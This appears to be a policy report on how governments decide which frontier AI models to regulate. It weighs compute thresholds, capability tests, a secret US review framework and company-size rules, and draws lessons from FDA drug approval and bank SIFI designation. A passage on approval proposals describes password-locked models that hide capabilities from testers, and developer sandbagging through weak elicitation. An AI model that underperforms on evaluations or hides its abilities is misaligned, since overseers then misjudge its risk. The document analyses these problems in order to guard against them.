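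Because the government runs the tests, a developer can't lower a model's score by making little effort to elicit its capabilities. But developers decide whether to submit a model, and the order doesn't penalise them for not submitting one. Ball and Ramakrishnan warned in 2025 that rules triggered by dangerous capabilities would give developers "quite perverse incentives" to avoid investigating and disclosing them. Government testing removes much of that problem, but only for the models that officials see.

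Critics have focused on who judges the models. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the final decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI companies. Federal agencies would keep the final decision. This should reduce errors, but it would not give a reluctant developer any new reason to submit its model.

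How voluntary the review is depends on what happens to developers that refuse. An analysis on Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have made the review compulsory in this order, because he cited no statute allowing it and Congress had passed no new one. Ten days later, though, the Commerce Department used export law to take two models offline. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review has been voluntary in name only since then. The think tank, a frequent critic of the administration, points to OpenAI, which limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request on June 26 and received approval for a broad launch on July 8.

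The sequence of events fits that interpretation, but we can't tell from it what OpenAI would have done without the Anthropic order. If developers believe that officials will punish a refusal, they comply with the general criterion partly because they fear a named order. That threat makes it riskier to keep a powerful model from officials. It also makes a developer's treatment depend on its relations with the administration, which a general criterion should avoid.

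### A secret threshold

The administration finished the framework for these reviews in early August. At a White House meeting on August 4, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies agreed to it. The public has not seen the text, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) collected what sources and press reports said about it. The framework reportedly covers models that are closed-source, state of the art and a risk to national security, but a person familiar with the briefing said that nobody had clearly defined the last two terms. Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, rather than early versions.

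A late submission lets officials see more accurately what the public would get. But by then the developer has usually been using the model internally for some time, and changes are more expensive. Officials would also need a version without safeguards, because testing the launch version would reveal only the capabilities the public can access.

The framework may also affect internal use. According to the reports Nolan describes, the model stays in a high-security environment during the review, and the company limits its own employees' access. Few earlier proposals dealt with internal deployment. If a company's researchers depend on their newest model, 30 days of limited access may harm the company more than a month of delayed sales, which gives it another reason not to submit the model.

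Keeping the threshold secret makes it harder to evade. If a developer knew that the limit was 70 points and its model scored 74, it could weaken the model slightly or train it to do badly on the kinds of task in the test. Without knowing the limit or the tasks, it can't tell how much to weaken the model and may make its product worse for no benefit. Publishing the tests could also show attackers which abilities the NSA considers most useful.

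The disadvantage is that developers can't plan if they don't know whether a model will qualify. They can't tell whether to leave 30 days free before launch, or whether a planned improvement will lead to government involvement. The order partly addresses this by letting developers ask whether a model qualifies, but every answer reveals something about the threshold. On a 100-point scale, a developer that could submit versions of any strength would need only seven yes-or-no answers to find the threshold to within a point. Nobody would do this with a single model, but a large company that submits several models a year will gradually learn where the threshold is, which a start-up can't do with one model and one answer.

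Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, makes a similar complaint about the whole framework, which the large companies have read but most open-source developers have not. A coalition of groups from the left and the right wants the White House to publish it. Officials could publish the procedure, the deadlines, the kinds of ability they test and the consequences of exceeding the threshold, and still keep the advantage of secrecy by leaving only the tasks and the exact threshold classified. Developers could then plan for a review, even if they couldn't be sure of the result.

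The framework also seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nolan points out that this excludes the Chinese models that worry Washington most, such as those from DeepSeek and Alibaba. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), experts warn that the exemption could give Chinese competitors an advantage. The gap is also a serious safety problem because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied, whereas a developer can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did within hours. However, a voluntary review would probably not have attracted Chinese developers anyway, and some American makers of open models fear that customers will prefer models the government has approved.

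The framework was still secret in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), and no public version seems to have appeared by early December. Conner lists basic questions that outsiders still can't answer, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether companies may share their models with other governments. He also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two sources are not independent.

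### Company size

Rules based on company size avoid many of these measurement problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, for example, covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Officials would not have to decide what counts as a new model or which computing operations to count. The test would also need fewer updates, because the group of frontier companies, which they put at five to ten in the United States, changes more slowly than the models.

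Once such a rule covers a company, the company has the same duties whether it calls a model a breakthrough or a modest improvement, and it gains nothing by skipping a test. Ball and Ramakrishnan would require covered companies to report regularly on any major new capabilities they have found and how they looked for them, with an extra report before any especially risky decision. A company could not avoid these reports by calling a new model an update or by keeping the model in-house.

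The same feature limits company-size rules. Officials can use them to decide whose models to watch, but not which of those models to restrict. If officials then restrict individual models based on the reports, companies again have an incentive to understate capabilities. Company size is therefore a better trigger for duties such as reporting, security and outside audits than for limits on who may use a model.

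The two state laws use both company size and training compute as criteria. SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same revenue threshold. An earlier version, which the state legislature passed in June 2025, instead covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Both laws require developers to report serious safety incidents.

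A revenue test can cover a new company later than a spending test would. Suppose a company starts in January 2026, spends $2 billion on research that year, releases its first model in March 2027 and earns $3 billion by December. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would cover it from the start because it planned to spend more than $1 billion. SB 53 uses the previous year's revenue, which would be zero for 2026, so the heavier duties would begin only in January 2028, ten months after the model's public release. A company that sells nothing and uses its model only internally might never reach the revenue limit, though it would still have the lighter duties that come with the compute threshold.

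Companies could try to avoid a size test by splitting themselves up and spreading their spending between the parts. Courts and regulators can already treat companies under common control as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such attempts to be obvious because there are so few companies to watch. Companies also usually want to grow, as Ball argued in 2024, so staying below a size limit works against their interests in a way that staying below a compute limit doesn't. However, some banks do manage their size to stay below the limits in banking rules.

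A more serious objection, which Ball and Ramakrishnan accept, is that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier. A small company might then release a model that helps people make biological weapons, and a rule for large developers would not cover it. They have no full answer, but they suggest a separate rule for smaller developers if there are few enough of them, and heavy spending on protecting infrastructure if there are too many. They argue that the largest developers would still need their own rules, because some dangers would appear first in their models.

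The White House also has a company-based arrangement, separate from the secret framework. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside auditors by December 31, with control standards and board reviews due in January. These auditors could examine everything a company does, including unannounced models. But the arrangement covers only companies that agreed to take part, not all companies that meet a criterion, so a large developer that stays out has no such duties. A company that joins can't be sure that its rivals will.

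### Any sensitive capability, or only a new one

Whoever writes a capability criterion must also choose what to compare the model with. Hoefer distinguishes between restricting any model that has a sensitive ability and restricting only those that materially add to what an adversary could already do with other tools.

The argument for looking at added risk is that restricting one of many similar models burdens American companies and their allies while denying a determined attacker very little. Anthropic used this kind of defence in June when it showed that other public models could find the same flaws. The argument for restricting any sensitive ability is that nobody can take an ability back once it has spread, so officials who wait for proof that a model adds something new may act too late. Hoefer thinks critics dismiss this second argument too easily, but he warns that almost every frontier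 model has some ability that officials could call sensitive, so they could end up restricting a very large number of models.

He expects officials to drift towards the broader approach because it is easier to administer. They only have to test one model, not compare it with all the others. A judgment about added risk also goes out of date quickly. If a Chinese company released an open-weight model with the same ability the next day, the reason for restricting the American one would largely disappear.

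A test of added risk can also fail gradually. Suppose officials restrict only models that add more than 10% to the abilities already available, and developers release ten models in a row that each add 8%. All ten pass, but together they more than double what an attacker can do. Officials could prevent this by comparing each model with what was available on a fixed date, but after a few years they would in effect be restricting every strong model.

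The two approaches also affect candour differently. If officials look for added risk, a developer has most reason to hide an ability that no other model has, which is the information defenders most need. It also has a reason to publicise what its rivals' models can do, which is useful, although officials should expect exaggeration. If any sensitive ability is enough, officials can assume that all frontier models have one, so a developer loses little by describing its model frankly. The broader rule therefore discourages candour less, but only if officials apply it to everyone. If they can't, and act only on the models they hear about, a broad definition of "sensitive" gives them grounds to restrict any developer that describes its model frankly.

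The reported terms of the White House framework combine the two approaches. "State of the art" is relative to other models, so a model could stop qualifying as better ones appear while remaining just as dangerous. "National security risk" could be judged by either approach. Until somebody defines these terms, a developer can't tell whether showing that its rivals' models are just as capable would help its case.

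### How the criteria compare

The criteria differ most in how early they apply and which dangerous models they miss. The table lists developer tests and government tests separately because a developer controls the results of its own tests but only decides whether to take part in the government's.

| Criterion | Dependence on the developer's word | Ease of gaming | Delay before it applies | Risk of missing a dangerous model |
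|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold alone | Low for the largest models, higher near the threshold | Moderate: developers can move work into stages that don't count | None, since the developer can estimate compute before training | High for small, efficient models |
| EU compute threshold with a right to contest | Moderate: the company supplies the evidence that its model is weak | Moderate: weak tests support a claim of weakness | Little for models above the threshold, longer for individual designation | Lower, because the Commission can designate smaller models |
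| Capability tests run by the developer | High | Easy: the developer can test less or put less effort into elicitation | Until the developer tests and reports | High if nobody checks the results |
| US government cyber tests | Low for a submitted model, but the developer decides whether to submit | Hard to game while the threshold is secret, easy to avoid by not taking part | Until the model is nearly ready for launch | High for open-weight models and for dangers other than cyberattacks |
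| Company size | Low, since officials can check accounts | Hard for the few largest companies | None for established companies, up to a year or more for new ones under a revenue test | Low for large developers, high for small ones |

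## Drug approval: reviewing every product before sale

Each approval or refusal by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) names one drug and one company, much as the June letter named two models and their maker. But a drug company can hardly complain that officials have singled it out, because its competitors must pass the same review before selling a new drug. Keeping quiet doesn't help the company either, because it can't sell the drug until it proves that the drug is safe and that it works.

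### From first trial to pharmacy

*Certified Safe* traces this system to 1937, when the company S.E. Massengill checked a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance and shipped 633 crates of it. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But the FDA had only 60 days to object, so a dangerous drug could still reach pharmacies if officials ran out of time. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly outside the United States, Congress gave the FDA 180 days and required trials of effectiveness as well as safety.

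Today a company first studies a drug's dosing and toxicity, then asks the FDA for permission to test it on people. Officials take up to 30 days to review this request. The voluntary US review of AI models is just as long, but the FDA's review only clears a company to begin trials. A drug usually goes through three phases of trials before approval, and each can last from a few months to four years.

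The company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in its application. Each trial's plan must state in advance what the company will measure and how it will analyse the data. After the trial, the company reports the results using those methods and gives the FDA the raw data so that its statisticians can check the analysis. Because officials know which trials exist, they can easily see when a result is missing, so a company can't run ten trials and submit only the best two.

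The FDA then takes six to ten months to review the full application, and its inspectors can visit the company's sites. After approval, companies must report harmful incidents, and officials review new data on safety and effectiveness every six to twelve months.

### What doctors and investors saw

For a long time, the public saw much less than the FDA did. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's files with what doctors could read in medical journals. The FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants it approved between 1987 and 2004 covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The researchers searched for a published article on each trial and, where they found none, asked the manufacturer whether one existed.

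| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen 51 trials, 48 of them apparently positive (94%). The FDA had counted 38 positive trials out of 74 (51%). The drugs also looked about a third more effective in the journals than in the FDA's data. Eleven articles presented questionable or negative trials as positive. Nine of them left out the result the trial was designed to measure, and the other two gave more prominence to a more favourable result.

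Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held back the bad results or journals had rejected them. Their method also can't detect a trial that a company hid from the FDA. The FDA's public files had gaps too. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* requested everything the FDA could release on six antidepressants, but the average improvement was missing for nine trials in which the drug had not clearly beaten a placebo.

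Companies have been just as selective in reporting refusals. When the FDA won't approve an application in its current form, it sends the company a *complete response letter* that lists the problems. Until recently it kept most of these letters confidential unless it later approved the drug, whereas the European regulator has to publish its reasons, according to Clinical Informatics News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015). Peter Lurie and five FDA colleagues, who could read the letters, compared them with the companies' press releases in *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015).

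Researchers examined all 61 drug applications that first received an FDA letter declining approval between August 2008 and June 2013, and divided the letters into 687 statements. The companies' press releases included 93 of them, or 14%. Companies issued no press release about 11 of the letters, and the releases for another 13 included none of the letters' statements. So for 24 of the 61 drugs, investors and patients learned none of the FDA's reasons from a press release.

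The 14% figure alone may be a little unfair, since nobody expects a press release to repeat a whole letter. Companies did better at disclosing the need for a new trial, which matters most to investors, and 19 of the 32 that needed one said so. But seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and only one of the press releases mentioned this.

The FDA can also refuse to review an application that is too deficient. In *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) found that companies had disclosed only 16 of 103 such refusals and 35 of the 644 reasons the FDA gave.

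### Registering trials and publishing refusals

Public registration makes it harder to hide a trial, because outsiders know it exists before anyone knows the result. The US government opened a public register in 2000, but few companies used it at first. In 2004, a group of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance. In 2005, registrations rose by 73% within five months. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and called for a public database of results.

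Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the earlier comparison in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, using 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals had accurately reported all 15 trials that the FDA considered positive and seven (47%) of the other 15. For the older drugs, they had accurately reported 11% of the trials that the FDA did not consider positive, by the new paper's count, which differs slightly from the 2008 count. Journals still exaggerated the newer drugs' benefit, but by about half as much as they had for the older ones.

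The paper also lists each trial's public registration number, which gives a rough idea of whether registration helped. All 22 trials with a number were published in some form, while six of the eight without one never were. But the unregistered trials may simply have been older, from a time when companies expected less scrutiny. Registration also didn't stop negative results from being presented favourably. Two registered trials with negative results appeared only in a joint article, which used a different statistical method and highlighted a positive result. Enforcement of the 2007 law has also been weak, with more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected.

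The FDA began to publish its refusals in bulk in July 2025, when it released more than 200 complete response letters. Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*, pointed out that all the drugs had later won approval and that most of the letters were already public. The larger change came in September, when the FDA released 89 letters about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn. According to Wicks and Butler (2025), in *Radical Transparency, Act II*, the public had never had access to such letters before. The FDA also promised to release new letters promptly.

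That promise lasted about seven months. In April 2026 the FDA suspended the policy after a law firm, acting for an unnamed drug company, petitioned for companies to have more say and for the FDA to remove all confidential information. The FDA posted 14 more letters in July, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after transparency policy paused* (2026). It has also proposed a rule to give the policy a firmer legal basis.

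Analysts quoted in BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* believe companies now describe refusals more fully. This is plausible because a company that expects the FDA to publish its letter has little to gain from a misleading press release. Repeating Lurie's comparison using recent letters would show how large the effect is. If the effect is real, a government that tests AI models could lead developers to be more candid in their system cards by publishing its own findings with the dangerous details removed.

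### Companies that have to come back

As far as anyone can tell, the companies behind those antidepressants gave the FDA much fuller results than doctors saw. One reason is that the FDA already had the trial plans and could inspect the data. Another is that the FDA, unlike doctors and investors, can withhold approval of a company's future drugs. Companies need a steady supply of new drugs because patents expire, and reviewers who have caught a company lying can demand more evidence for its next drug.

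Suppose that hiding a bad result would earn a company $300m, and that the FDA finds out one time in ten. If it does, each of the company's later applications takes a year longer, and each delay costs the company $400m. A company with ten more drugs in development then has an expected cost of $400m from cheating, which is more than it would gain. A company with only one more drug has an expected cost of $40m and would need some other deterrent, such as a large fine.

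*Certified Safe* argues that the same pressure would work on AI developers, perhaps even better, since new models overtake old ones every year. It suggests that Boeing was willing to mislead regulators about its 737 MAX partly because aircraft makers need approval for new designs less often. It concludes that AI companies would try to evade approval only in extraordinary circumstances. But approval may matter most in those circumstances. A developer that expects its next model to put it permanently ahead has little reason to worry about how officials will treat the one after that.

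### What approval would look like for AI

*Certified Safe* proposes a Federal AI Administration that would review every model whose developer plans to use more than 10²⁶ operations in training. Before training starts, the developer would give the agency the model's design, its training data, a timetable and a security plan, and would predict the model's test scores at several points during training.

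These predictions are a good defence against understatement because a developer gains most by being accurate. If it predicts scores that are too high, it has to pay for security it doesn't need, and if it predicts scores that are too low, officials may pause the training when the model does better than expected. But the developer also runs the tests during training, so it could predict a low score and then use weak elicitation to produce one. To catch this, officials would have to run some of those tests themselves.

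While the model trains, officials and the developer would agree on safety requirements and a test for each. After training, the developer would run the tests, and officials with full access to the model would repeat a sample of them, preferably without telling the developer which ones. Approval would cover a particular setting, such as use by trusted employees or by the general public. After release, the developer would retest the model with the latest elicitation methods, report incidents and accept inspections.

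*Certified Safe* admits that officials would struggle to detect two kinds of cheating and says both need much more research. A developer could get one model approved and release another. It could also train a model to imitate a weaker one unless the prompt contains a secret password, so officials would underestimate its capabilities even though they tested the model being released. Volkswagen did something similar with 11 million diesel vehicles, whose software reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. Regulators found out in 2015, when an employee disobeyed supervisors and told them.

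In the second kind, a developer copies the model as soon as the supervised training ends and lets its engineers use it in secret. The proposed safeguards are protections for whistleblowers, and hardware checks and model identifiers to confirm which model a company is running. None of these is reliable yet. Still, a training run of this size is hard to hide, so officials would at least know that the model existed and which company to inspect.

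### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A company applies to sell a drug for a stated use, so a trial can show whether the drug helps patients with that condition and what harm it does. A general-purpose model has no list of stated uses. *Certified Safe* would vary its requirements with the setting, but it acknowledges that officials may not think of every danger. Even the Airbus A380, which has one well-understood job, needed 32 special conditions on top of the standard rules for aircraft. The FDA also has about a century of experience with how drugs hurt people, and nobody has comparable data for AI.

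Poor testing also has different consequences for drugs and AI models. A drug trial with too few patients will often fail to show that the drug works, so the company has a strong reason to test properly. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a weak effort to find them makes the model look safer, which gives the developer a reason to test poorly. Drug companies face a similar temptation when they look for rare side effects, which a small trial can easily miss. For AI, the temptation affects the main question that officials want answered.

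A drug's composition also stays the same after approval, while developers retrain AI models and connect them to new tools. Under the proposal in *Certified Safe*, developers would repeat a representative sample of tests after significant changes, while the model stays available. This is a sensible compromise, because requiring a full new review after every change would discourage developers from fixing safety problems. But officials would get the test results only after the changed model was already in use.

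A drug maker has little use for an unapproved drug, but an AI developer can keep using an unapproved model internally. The proposal would also require approval for internal use, though secret copies would make that rule hard to enforce.

Refusing a model also achieves less than refusing a drug. When the FDA turns down a drug, patients don't get that compound, and a patent usually stops other companies from copying a successful one for years. But a rival may train a model with the same abilities as a refused one within months. An American rival would need approval too, but a foreign developer that publishes its model's weights might never apply. A refusal would therefore mostly delay access to those abilities, which is valuable if defenders use the time to repair their systems.

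### The cost of waiting

Every month of review also harms the people a product would have helped. Suppose a new drug, if good, would prevent 6,000 deaths a year, and the FDA takes eight months to review it. During the review of a good drug, 4,000 people die who might have lived. Now suppose one in ten such drugs is dangerous and would kill 50,000 people without a review. On average, reviewing then prevents 5,000 deaths per drug and causes 3,600. If only one in 20 is dangerous, reviewing prevents 2,500 deaths per drug and causes 3,800.

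FDA officials may give too little weight to the harm caused by delay. If they approve a drug that kills people, the victims can be identified and the press will ask who approved it. Patients who die waiting for a drug under review are much harder to identify, and few of their families will blame the FDA. An AI regulator would probably face the same pressure to move slowly. If it had held back Mythos Preview for eight months, for example, the bugs that the Firefox team fixed with it might have remained unfixed for most of that time.

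Speed matters even more in AI because, as *Certified Safe* points out, no developer's lead lasts longer than a year. A ten-month review could use up nearly all of that lead. Even if every developer waited equally long, the public would always be ten months behind, and foreign developers outside the system could catch up. To save time, tests would be planned during training under the proposal, and officials could check results as they arrive.

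More staff would help as well. The FDA spent about $4.6 billion on the safety of medical products in 2024, and company fees covered slightly more than half of that. An AI regulator would have far fewer products to review and could charge developers enough to hire the staff it needs. Because approval would depend on the setting, the regulator could also let vetted defenders use a model within weeks and take longer to decide on public release. Anthropic released its Mythos models in roughly this order, but it chose the first users itself.

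## Designating systemically important financial firms

The FDA can treat drug companies alike because it reviews every new drug. Financial regulators have no such review for the many insurers, lenders and investment funds that aren't banks, so Congress let them single out the few that matter most to the financial system. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a council of regulators may name such a firm and have the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervise it. People in finance call a firm named this way a *systemically important financial institution*, or SIFI. Like the June letter to Anthropic, a designation applies to one named company. But the council must use factors that Congress published in advance, give the company a hearing and reconsider its decision every year.

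### From screening to designation

Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) in response to the financial crisis of 2008, when the government rescued the insurer AIG because its losses threatened so many other firms. The Treasury secretary chairs the council, and its members include the heads of the federal financial regulators and an independent insurance expert.

In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, the federal judge Rosemary Collyer (2016) sets out the legal test. At least 85% of a company's revenue or assets must be financial. The council can then designate the company if its "material financial distress" could threaten the country's financial stability, or if its size, connections or mix of business could. Material financial distress roughly means that the company is close to insolvency or default. Congress listed ten factors for the council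 to consider, including how heavily the company borrows, how much it relies on short-term funding, how closely it is tied to other large firms and how strictly another regulator already supervises it. After a designation, the Federal Reserve sets requirements for the company's capital, its liquid assets and its plans for its own failure.

Under its 2012 guidance, the council first compared a broad group of companies on standard figures such as assets, debt and leverage. It then studied those that stood out, mostly using public data and other regulators' files. A company learned it was under consideration only after the council had chosen it for an in-depth review, and it could not submit evidence until then.

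The insurer MetLife received this notice on July 16, 2013. Over the following year, its representatives met the council's staff 12 times, and the company handed over more than 21,000 pages. The council proposed a designation in September 2014, held a hearing in November and approved the designation by nine votes to one on December 18. MetLife had 17 months between the notice and the designation, compared with the 90 minutes Anthropic had to take down its models.

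The council now contacts companies earlier. Its latest proposed guidance, in the Federal Register (2026), mostly keeps the procedure of the 2019 and 2023 versions. The council would notify a company at least 60 days before voting on an in-depth review, and staff would tell the company which risks they saw. The company could voluntarily submit evidence at this stage. After the in-depth review, two-thirds of the voting members, including the Treasury secretary, would have to support a proposed designation. The company could contest it at a private hearing, and a final designation would need the same majority.

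The council would publish its reasons after the final vote, without the confidential parts. It does not intend to name a company before then unless the company has already disclosed that it is under review. A company that the council clears therefore doesn't have to explain the review to its investors. The council must reconsider each designation once a year and end any that no longer meets the legal test.

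### GE Capital shrinks

The council designated AIG and GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, in July 2013. It added the insurer Prudential that September and MetLife in December 2014. AIG accepted its designation, while Prudential contested its own at a hearing and lost. The Federal Reserve supervised both until the council released them, AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018.

GE Capital got its designation removed sooner by changing its business. Nine council members had voted to designate it and none had opposed, according to FSOC's *Resolution Approving Final Determination Regarding General Electric Capital Corporation, Inc* (2013). According to Shearman's *US FSOC Votes to Rescind Designation of GE Capital as SIFI* (2016), they were worried about its reliance on short-term borrowing from other financial firms and its leading position in several funding markets. A company that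 borrows this way may have to sell assets quickly if its lenders stop renewing their loans.

In April 2015 General Electric announced that it would sell most of GE Capital. It expected about $16 billion in after-tax charges in a single quarter, and promised to work with regulators to end the designation. Gulf Times reported that the company's commercial paper, a kind of short-term debt, would fall from $43 billion at the time of the designation to $5 billion by the end of 2015. By March 31, 2016, when GE Capital asked to be released from the designation, it had cut its assets from $549 billion to $265 billion, according to Monitor Daily. According to the U.S. Treasury, the council's staff met the company in April and May and consulted its other regulators, including one in Britain, and the council voted on June 28 to release it.

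Accounts differ on why GE did this. Weinberger (2015) reported in *GE To Provide Road Map For Firms To Escape SIFI-Dom* that GE made the sale largely to escape the designation, and FedFin's *With GE Capital Wind-Down, Regulators Notch a Big Win* notes that GE's chief executive named this as one of his goals. In its request for release, GE said it made the change primarily to concentrate on its industrial businesses. Braithwaite, Jopson and Chon (2015) reported in *GE Capital succumbs to changing regulatory climate* that executives also stressed that GE Capital was worth more apart from its parent. These explanations are compatible, because stricter supervision made GE Capital more expensive to own.

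I would be wrong to call this evasion on the strength of GE's motive alone.

The council had designated GE Capital because of its short-term borrowing and its place in funding markets, and GE greatly reduced both. Congress wanted designation to have this kind of effect. It would have been evasion if GE had, for example, paid off the short-term debt a week before the annual review and borrowed it back afterwards. Lofchie's *FSOC Rescinds "Systemically Important" Designation of GE Capital* quotes Treasury secretary Jack Lew, who called designation a "two-way process" when the council released the company. In 2015, the Bipartisan Policy Center's *A Major Test for Dodd-Frank* had questioned whether a company could ever leave once the council had named it, and GE Capital's release showed that one could.

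The sale may have helped GE Capital more than the financial system. Other firms bought the loans, and the overall risk fell only if those firms used more stable funding, such as bank deposits. If they also relied on short-term borrowing, some of the risk moved to them.

An AI developer that removed a dangerous ability from its model, or limited who could use the model, would be acting like General Electric. A developer that tested its model less would be evading the rule. But GE had an industrial business to return to, while a developer that gave up its strongest model would lose its main product. The developer therefore has more reason to resist or to hide what the model can do.

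### MetLife goes to court

MetLife sued and, while the case was pending, announced plans to separate much of its US retail business, partly because it expected higher capital requirements. In March 2016 Collyer cancelled the designation. She applied a test that favours the government, asking only whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious", and found that it was, for two reasons.

One was that the council had departed from its own guidance without admitting it. The guidance divided the evidence into six categories. Three (size, connections, and how hard the company would be to replace) concerned the damage its distress could do. The other three (borrowing, short-term funding, and existing supervision) concerned how vulnerable it was to distress. With MetLife, the council treated all six as evidence of potential damage and refused to assess how likely distress was. Collyer accepted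 that an agency may change its approach if it acknowledges the change and gives good reasons, but the council's lawyers insisted that its approach had not changed.

The council had also promised to ask whether a company's distress would disrupt markets badly enough to significantly damage the economy. Instead, it mostly added up what other firms had at stake, and Collyer objected that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction". For instance, the council noted that holders of $30.6 billion of one kind of MetLife security "could sustain losses", but not how much they would lose or which of them would get into trouble. It also declined to subtract $48.7 billion for collateral, arguing that a rush to sell it could push down prices and hurt others. Collyer pointed out that the council had not estimated that effect either.

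She also ruled against the council because it had deliberately ignored what designation would cost MetLife. She relied on a 2015 Supreme Court decision against the Environmental Protection Agency, which had refused to consider about $9.6 billion a year in costs when it decided to regulate power plants. MetLife had argued that billions of dollars in new costs could make it more likely to fail, and the council never answered that argument.

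The ruling is a limited precedent. Collyer did not find that MetLife was safe, and she rejected its argument that its foreign business made it ineligible for designation. Lambert (2016) reports in *MetLife's 'too big to fail' tag is 'arbitrary, capricious'* that Lew strongly disagreed with her and that the government planned to appeal. A later administration dropped the appeal in 2018, so no higher court decided whether Collyer was right.

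Her reasoning still suggests what a regulator should be able to show when it names one firm. A list of an AI model's capabilities resembles the council's list of exposures. To predict harm from it, officials would have to estimate what attackers could do with the model that they couldn't do already, and how much harm would follow. They would also have to consider the drawbacks of restricting the model, including the risk that withdrawing it leaves defenders worse off, much as MetLife said that regulation might weaken it.

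The council lost largely because it had published detailed guidance that a judge could compare with its decision. An agency that publishes no guidance is harder to challenge on these grounds, so courts that strictly enforce published standards may give agencies a reason to keep them vague.

### Just below the line

Under the original Dodd-Frank rules, a bank holding company (a company that owns a bank) automatically came under stricter supervision once it had $50 billion in assets. Congress raised the main threshold to $250 billion in 2018. With a fixed threshold, the council doesn't have to decide whether a particular bank is dangerous. A bank can't avoid the rule by disclosing less, because its assets appear in its accounts, but it can change its assets to stay below the threshold.

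Suppose a rule costs a bank $20 million a year once it reaches $10 billion in assets, and each extra $1 billion of assets earns it $10 million a year. A bank that could grow to $11 billion would earn $10 million more but pay $20 million to comply, so it stops just short of $10 billion. Reaching the threshold is profitable only for banks that can grow past $12 billion. If all banks reason this way, many will cluster just below $10 billion, and few will have between $10 billion and $12 billion.

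An economist can also run this calculation backwards. If the gap above the threshold is $2 billion wide and each billion would have earned $10m a year, the rule must cost banks about $20m a year. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) used this idea to estimate the cost of Dodd-Frank from distortions in the sizes of US banks. It found substantial costs, but much smaller ones than the banks had reported. An AI regulator could check developers' complaints the same way if there were enough models near a threshold to see a pattern, but there are probably too few frontier developers for that.

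Regulators score the largest international banks on their size, links to other financial firms, complexity, cross-border business and how hard they would be to replace. A higher score can mean a higher capital requirement. The score has relied heavily on figures from the end of the financial year, so banks can lower it by cutting back for a few days. Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2022), in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest*, found that these banks cut back a range of activities at year-end, which lowered their requirements. Banks with more to gain, and banks whose balance sheets were easier to adjust, cut back more. This makes an ordinary seasonal lull a less likely explanation, because a lull would affect banks whether or not a lower score helped them.

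In an invented example, a bank could save $250m a year in capital costs by reporting $200bn less in short-term lending, which earns a margin of 0.2%, or $400m a year. If regulators count only the year-end figure, the bank can get that saving by withdrawing the money for five days, at a cost of about $5m. If they use a daily average, it would have to stop this lending all year and lose $400m to save $250m, so it keeps lending.

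A bank that stays at $9.9 billion is a little smaller, though it may be no less risky than one with $10.1 billion. A bank that shrinks for five days, however, is as dangerous as before for the rest of the year, and it may disrupt markets by withdrawing its lending.

AI developers could likewise keep training compute just below a threshold, or test a model the week before they connect it to better tools. Averaging a capability over time wouldn't help much, because a model that is dangerous for one month can do lasting harm. Officials would do better to test at times the developer can't predict.

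### From firms to activities

In December 2019 the council rewrote its guidance. It committed to weighing costs against benefits and to assessing how likely a company was to fall into distress, the two analyses missing from the MetLife decision. It would also now start by looking for risky *activities*, meaning products or practices that could cause trouble at any firm, and asking existing regulators to deal with them. It would consider designating a company only if this didn't work.

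The main argument for this approach is fairness between competitors. If two firms sell the same product and the council designates only one, customers may move to the other for reasons unrelated to quality or efficiency, and the risk moves with them. A rule about the activity covers both firms. But the council accepts that coordinating several agencies can take longer and be less precise than acting against one company. Its formal recommendations to other regulators aren't binding, and if no regulator covers an activity, the council can only ask Congress for a new law.

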